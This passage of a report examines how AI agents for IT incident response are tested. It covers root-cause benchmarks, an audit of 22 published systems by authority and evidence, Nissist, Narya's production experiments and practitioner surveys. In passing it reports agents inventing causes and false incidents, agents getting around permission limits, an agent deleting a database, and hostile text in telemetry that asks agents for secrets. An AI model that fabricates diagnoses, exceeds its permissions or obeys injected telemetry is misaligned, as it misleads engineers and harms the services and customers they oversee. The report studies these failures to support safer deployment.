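OpenRCA 2.0 adds labels to 500 cases for each step between the cause and the symptoms. Zhao and colleagues report that 76.0% of answers named the correct service, 61.5% had a verified path from cause to symptom, and 20.7% found the complete set of causes. If every answer with a verified path also named the correct service, about one in five correct answers had no verified path.

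In the payment incident, an agent might blame the payment service because its latency graph has the highest peak, and explain the peak as a surge in customers. The agent would have named the right service, but someone who acted on its explanation would add servers, each with the same unlimited cache.

Older datasets make such lucky answers easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most of these datasets' cases, the faulty service shows the most prominent symptom, so a method can find it through simple correlation. That method would fail on a real system where a faulty payment service causes worse symptoms in the checkout service that depends on it.

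Some agents invent a cause. Fu and colleagues found that the weakest model on ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 on-call tasks, invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. ORCA-bench also includes 195 cases in which nothing is wrong. Most other tests have few such cases or none, although on-call engineers see many false alarms.

Healthy systems seem especially hard for agents. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four agents on a practice shop. Without their company's product, Claude Code spent nearly four times as long on questions about the healthy shop as on questions about a broken one, and used seven times as many tokens. Some agents reported incidents that didn't exist. The company benefits from such results because it sells software that gives agents a map of likely causes, but the finding is consistent with STRATUS's false alarms on healthy services.

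### What a practice system leaves out

Researchers need to know the right repair before they can score an agent's repair. Incident-Arena accepts a task only if a scripted repair passes and doing nothing fails. SRE-Marathon accepts a fault only if the system recovers once the researchers remove it. These rules make the tests fair, but they exclude outages like Amazon's in October 2025, for which no recovery procedure existed. Zhao and colleagues add that injected faults differ from gradual failures and from failures that start at an outside supplier. Even Incident-Arena's three minutes of traffic could miss a memory leak that takes hours to return.

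Ownership is also much simpler in a test. No agent has to find out which of several hundred teams runs a service, persuade that team to act, or wait for someone to wake up. The tests also give agents little reason to ask for help. In Incident-Arena, an agent that stopped and handed its evidence to an engineer would fail, just like one that damaged the database. Zhao and colleagues propose counting a well-judged escalation as a correct outcome, which would make the scores more useful to a company that wants its agents to ask for help when they need it.

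In most tests, the agent is also the only one making repairs, so STRATUS's assumption that nobody else changes the system holds there, but it fails in many outages.

Most scores weight all failures equally. Suppose agent A repairs 65 of 100 incidents and leaves the rest unchanged, while agent B repairs 70 and makes ten worse. If each repair saves half an hour of downtime and each worsened incident adds four hours, A saves 32.5 hours. B saves 35 hours but adds 40, so customers would be better off without it, even though its success rate is higher.

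## An audit of 22 published systems

Practice systems can show whether an agent repairs injected faults, but a company that gives an agent write access to a live service also needs evidence from live services. To see how much of that evidence researchers have published, Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models as part of their survey of the field. They recorded how much authority each system had during testing and how strong the test was.

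### How they chose and graded the systems

Zhao and colleagues searched the main computing libraries, two collections of machine-learning papers and a preprint server, then followed citations. Their search ended in August 2026. They accepted preprints but excluded marketing claims. They included a system only if it had been tested on an operations task that made clear which stage of an incident it handled and what authority it had.

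The audit covers only some of the published systems, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many papers they found or rejected. They discuss OpsAgent, which Lenovo ran on more than 10,000 incidents, but leave it out of the audit tables without giving a reason. Thirteen of the 22 systems date from 2024 or earlier, and only one is from 2026.

The audit classifies each system by what it did in its test, regardless of what its designers intended. For example, one team had language models write scripts that reconfigure servers. Running those scripts in production would be a supervised action, but the team only tested whether they worked, so the system counts as an adviser. mABC, in which several agents vote on the cause of an incident, is also an adviser because its agents work from evidence that someone else supplies.

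Evidence has its own scale, shown here with an imaginary agent that rolls back payment releases.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An untested concept | A company publishes a design for the agent |
| E1 | A benchmark | The agent repairs injected faults in a practice shop |
| E2 | A replay of production data | The agent proposes repairs for last year's incidents |
| E3 | A deployment or user study | Payment engineers use the agent at work |
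| E4 | A controlled production outcome | The company compares recovery and harm with and without the agent |

A grade applies only to the part that researchers tested. If a company runs a log collector in production but has tried its diagnosis model only on old incidents, the diagnosis model doesn't get an E3. The audit excludes systems with no grade above E0.

A system with a lower grade can have better evidence on a particular question. STRATUS has only an E1, but its tests measured whether the service recovered, while the evidence for several E3 systems showed only that engineers used their advice.

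### Who acts, and on what evidence

The table counts each system once, under its highest grade.

| Authority during testing | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Investigate read-only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Act with approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act alone within set limits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Twelve of the systems diagnose incidents and only four deal with mitigation. Zhao and colleagues say evidence is lacking at higher levels because testing an agent that acts on a live service exposes customers to the errors the researchers want to measure.

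The empty third row is the most surprising because approval is the usual compromise between advice and autonomy. Azure SRE Agent works this way in Review mode, but none of these 22 papers tested an agent that prepares a repair and waits for an engineer to approve it. The audit therefore offers no evidence on how many bad repairs an approver would catch.

Zhao and colleagues also repeat the mislabelled accuracy figure from the Flow-of-Action paper.

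### Nissist and its 20 engineers

Nissist, one of the two systems in the last row, helps Microsoft's on-call engineers follow troubleshooting guides. The Nissist paper (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among about 1,000 serious incidents, those with a guide took 60% less time to mitigate on average. The guides may not account for the whole difference, since teams tend to write them for faults they have seen before.

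A language model first breaks the guides and the records of past repairs into small pieces. Each piece has a purpose, an action and links from possible results to the next step. Suppose an engineer reports that one service has lost its connection to another. Nissist finds the matching piece and runs its query, which shows that the network readings have been mostly zero for 30 minutes. That result links to the question of whether other clusters have the same problem, which Nissist then investigates unprompted. The next step can come from another team's guide, which an engineer might never have found. When Nissist has no function for an action, it hands that step to the engineer.

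In the study, 20 new and experienced engineers each worked on the same five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand.

| Incidents | Mitigated without human help | Steps that needed a person | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 77.19% | 11.28% | 98.93% |
| Hard | 52.63% | 15.79% | 94.85% |

Reductions of that size would turn an hour's work into 39 seconds for a simple incident and about three minutes for a hard one. An and colleagues don't report the actual times. Twenty engineers can't all repair the same live incident, so they presumably worked on past incidents, where a wrong step couldn't hurt anyone.

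The percentages also don't fit the design. If half of the 100 attempts were made by hand, the other 50 used Nissist, and no whole number of successes in 50 or fewer attempts gives 77.19%. Forty-four successes in 57 attempts would, and 19 engineers would make 57 attempts if each handled three simple incidents with Nissist. The figure for hard incidents fits 19 engineers with two incidents each. Perhaps everyone used Nissist on every incident, but then it's unclear where the manual times came from.

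Nissist's place in the last row is also debatable. An and colleagues call it a copilot and describe the process as semi-automated. They give a worked example whose steps are diagnostic, and they don't say which actions in the study, if any, changed a service. Under the rule that only tested behaviour counts, Nissist might belong with the read-only investigators. STRATUS would then be the only audited system with a clear test of independent repair, and that test used practice services.

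### Narya, measured on live machines

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature comes from Narya, an older Microsoft system with no language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya's first 15 months in production, starting in June 2019. Narya protects virtual machines, the software-defined computers that Azure's customers rent. A physical host runs many of them, and they all stop if it fails.

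Narya uses 51 hand-written rules and a machine-learning model to predict which hosts will fail. It then picks from a short list of responses: stop placing new virtual machines on the host, move the running ones elsewhere, reload the host's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, send the host for diagnosis, or do nothing. Before Narya, Azure handled every such host with the same fixed plan.

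For each type of warning, Narya randomly assigned hosts to different responses and compared the results. A host that triggered the same warning again got the same response, so that its history wasn't split between groups. Narya counted interruptions from the moment it chose a response, so that failures that happened before a slow response began still counted against it. It also counted interruptions on the hosts that received the moved machines. Some experiments used a learning algorithm that gradually favoured the better response but kept trying the others.

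The measure was the annual interruption rate:

AIR = (interruptions ÷ total days of virtual-machine operation) × 365 × 100

If 10,000 virtual machines run for 30 days with 50 interruptions, the rate is about 6.1 interruptions a year for every 100 machines.

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old plan. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35.4%. Monthly reductions from January to August 2020 were mostly between 20% and 40%. These figures cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya handles, so the percentage reduction across all Azure interruptions was smaller.

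This measurement was possible because Azure could count interruptions automatically and had hundreds to thousands of cases a day. Even so, the median experiment took 29.5 days to find a winner, the slowest took 140, and two ended without one.

The responses were also mild enough to try on customers. Narya missed about half of the failures, and about one in five of its predictions was wrong. A wrong prediction usually causes only a brief pause as a virtual machine is moved off a healthy host, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that deleted things. Levy and colleagues also limited how often Narya could act, banned some responses for certain faults, and monitored customers' support tickets for harm that the interruption rate didn't capture.

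The experiments overturned some expert judgements. For one disk fault, reloading the operating system had looked promising in offline tests, but it never succeeded on the 51 hosts where Narya tried it in production, because the hosts failed the preliminary checks. For another fault, the old plan sent hosts for diagnosis after a week. Returning them to service instead prevented about half of the interruptions from that fault.

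An ordinary software team would struggle to repeat this. Suppose the payment team wants to compare restarts with rollbacks, and the fault returns after 50% of restarts but only 35% of rollbacks. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 170 incidents for each remedy, which would take more than six years at one suitable incident a week. The team could pool similar incidents from many services, but the more those incidents differed, the less the result would apply to payments.

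Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a system that builds on Narya. It has been in operation since 2024 and has reduced reboots by a further 36% or more.

### Eight failure modes

Zhao and colleagues also list eight ways in which agents for IT operations fail.

| Failure | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible cause with no telemetry behind it | Claims lack sources or contradict known facts | Log the evidence and separate facts from inferences |
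| Outdated knowledge | Wrong software version or an old validation date | Check that a runbook still applies |
| Too much text hides the decisive fact | Repeated broad queries or unstable answers | Narrow the search and link summaries to raw records |
| Wrong or excessive use of tools | Spent budget or queries that add little | Set a budget for each tool and stop loops |
| A harmful change | A failed precondition or a worse service after a small trial | Limit permissions, require approval, try it on a small part first and be ready to roll back |
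| Hostile text in telemetry | Untrusted text asks for secrets or gives commands | Treat telemetry as data and filter output |
| Agents share a false assumption | Agreement without independent evidence | Use different kinds of checks and assign one agent to look for counterevidence |
| People accept a fluent but uncertain diagnosis | Quick reviews that skip the evidence | Show the uncertainty and evidence, and make escalation easy |

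Zhao and colleagues don't estimate how common each failure is. Some warning signs are much easier to detect than others. Software can detect when an agent has used up its budget, but someone has to trace where each agent got its facts to discover that the agents' agreement means little.

Other failures show no warning signs in time to stop them. A search for unsourced claims would not have caught Claude's wrong cache diagnosis at Anthropic, because the diagnosis was based on an accurate chart. The PocketOS deletion took only seconds.

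### What practitioners say they deploy

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. The survey received 306 responses, and the paper analyses the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025 and covered many kinds of work, from insurance claims to chemistry, but only a few teams worked on incidents.

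The builders limit how much their agents do without human intervention. Of the 60 who answered, 68% said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. Six teams limit the damage an agent could do by giving it read-only access, and three do so by running it in a sandbox, a copy isolated from live systems. One team puts its own functions between the agent and the production tools. Another gives the agent the same permissions as its user, but reports that agents can get around these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

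One of the interviewed teams has a site reliability agent that writes bug reports and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agents and relied on user feedback, expert review or live comparisons between versions. The reliability team took months to collect and label test data.

These answers come from a different kind of source and support the audit's finding that most agents have little authority. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of authority. A read-only agent can safely run a hundred queries, but the PocketOS agent deleted a database with one request. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show how many of these agents could change a live system. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice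 is.

### Systems missing from the audit

The audit can miss agents that companies use but have not described in a published paper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names two incident-response systems that are absent from the audit: Azure SRE Agent and a trial at the telecom company Telstra, in which agents detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. Excluding marketing claims is reasonable, but the resulting counts describe published research and may understate how much authority companies already give their agents.

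The survey also omits the Azure Networking system and doesn't cite Malik's paper on it. Malik posted the paper in June, two months before the search ended. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the omission. Their search terms included microservices and Kubernetes, which may not have matched a paper about routers and switches. They also required enough detail about industrial systems, and Malik doesn't say how many incidents the agents handled.

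On the audit's scales, Azure Networking would probably count as acting alone within set limits, with E3 evidence. It would be the first system in that row with evidence from a live deployment, since Nissist's E3 evidence comes from a user study. The E4 column would still be empty because Malik reports no controlled comparison. But the network had about 3,000 incidents a day, so it may well have enough similar cases of common faults to run experiments like Narya's.
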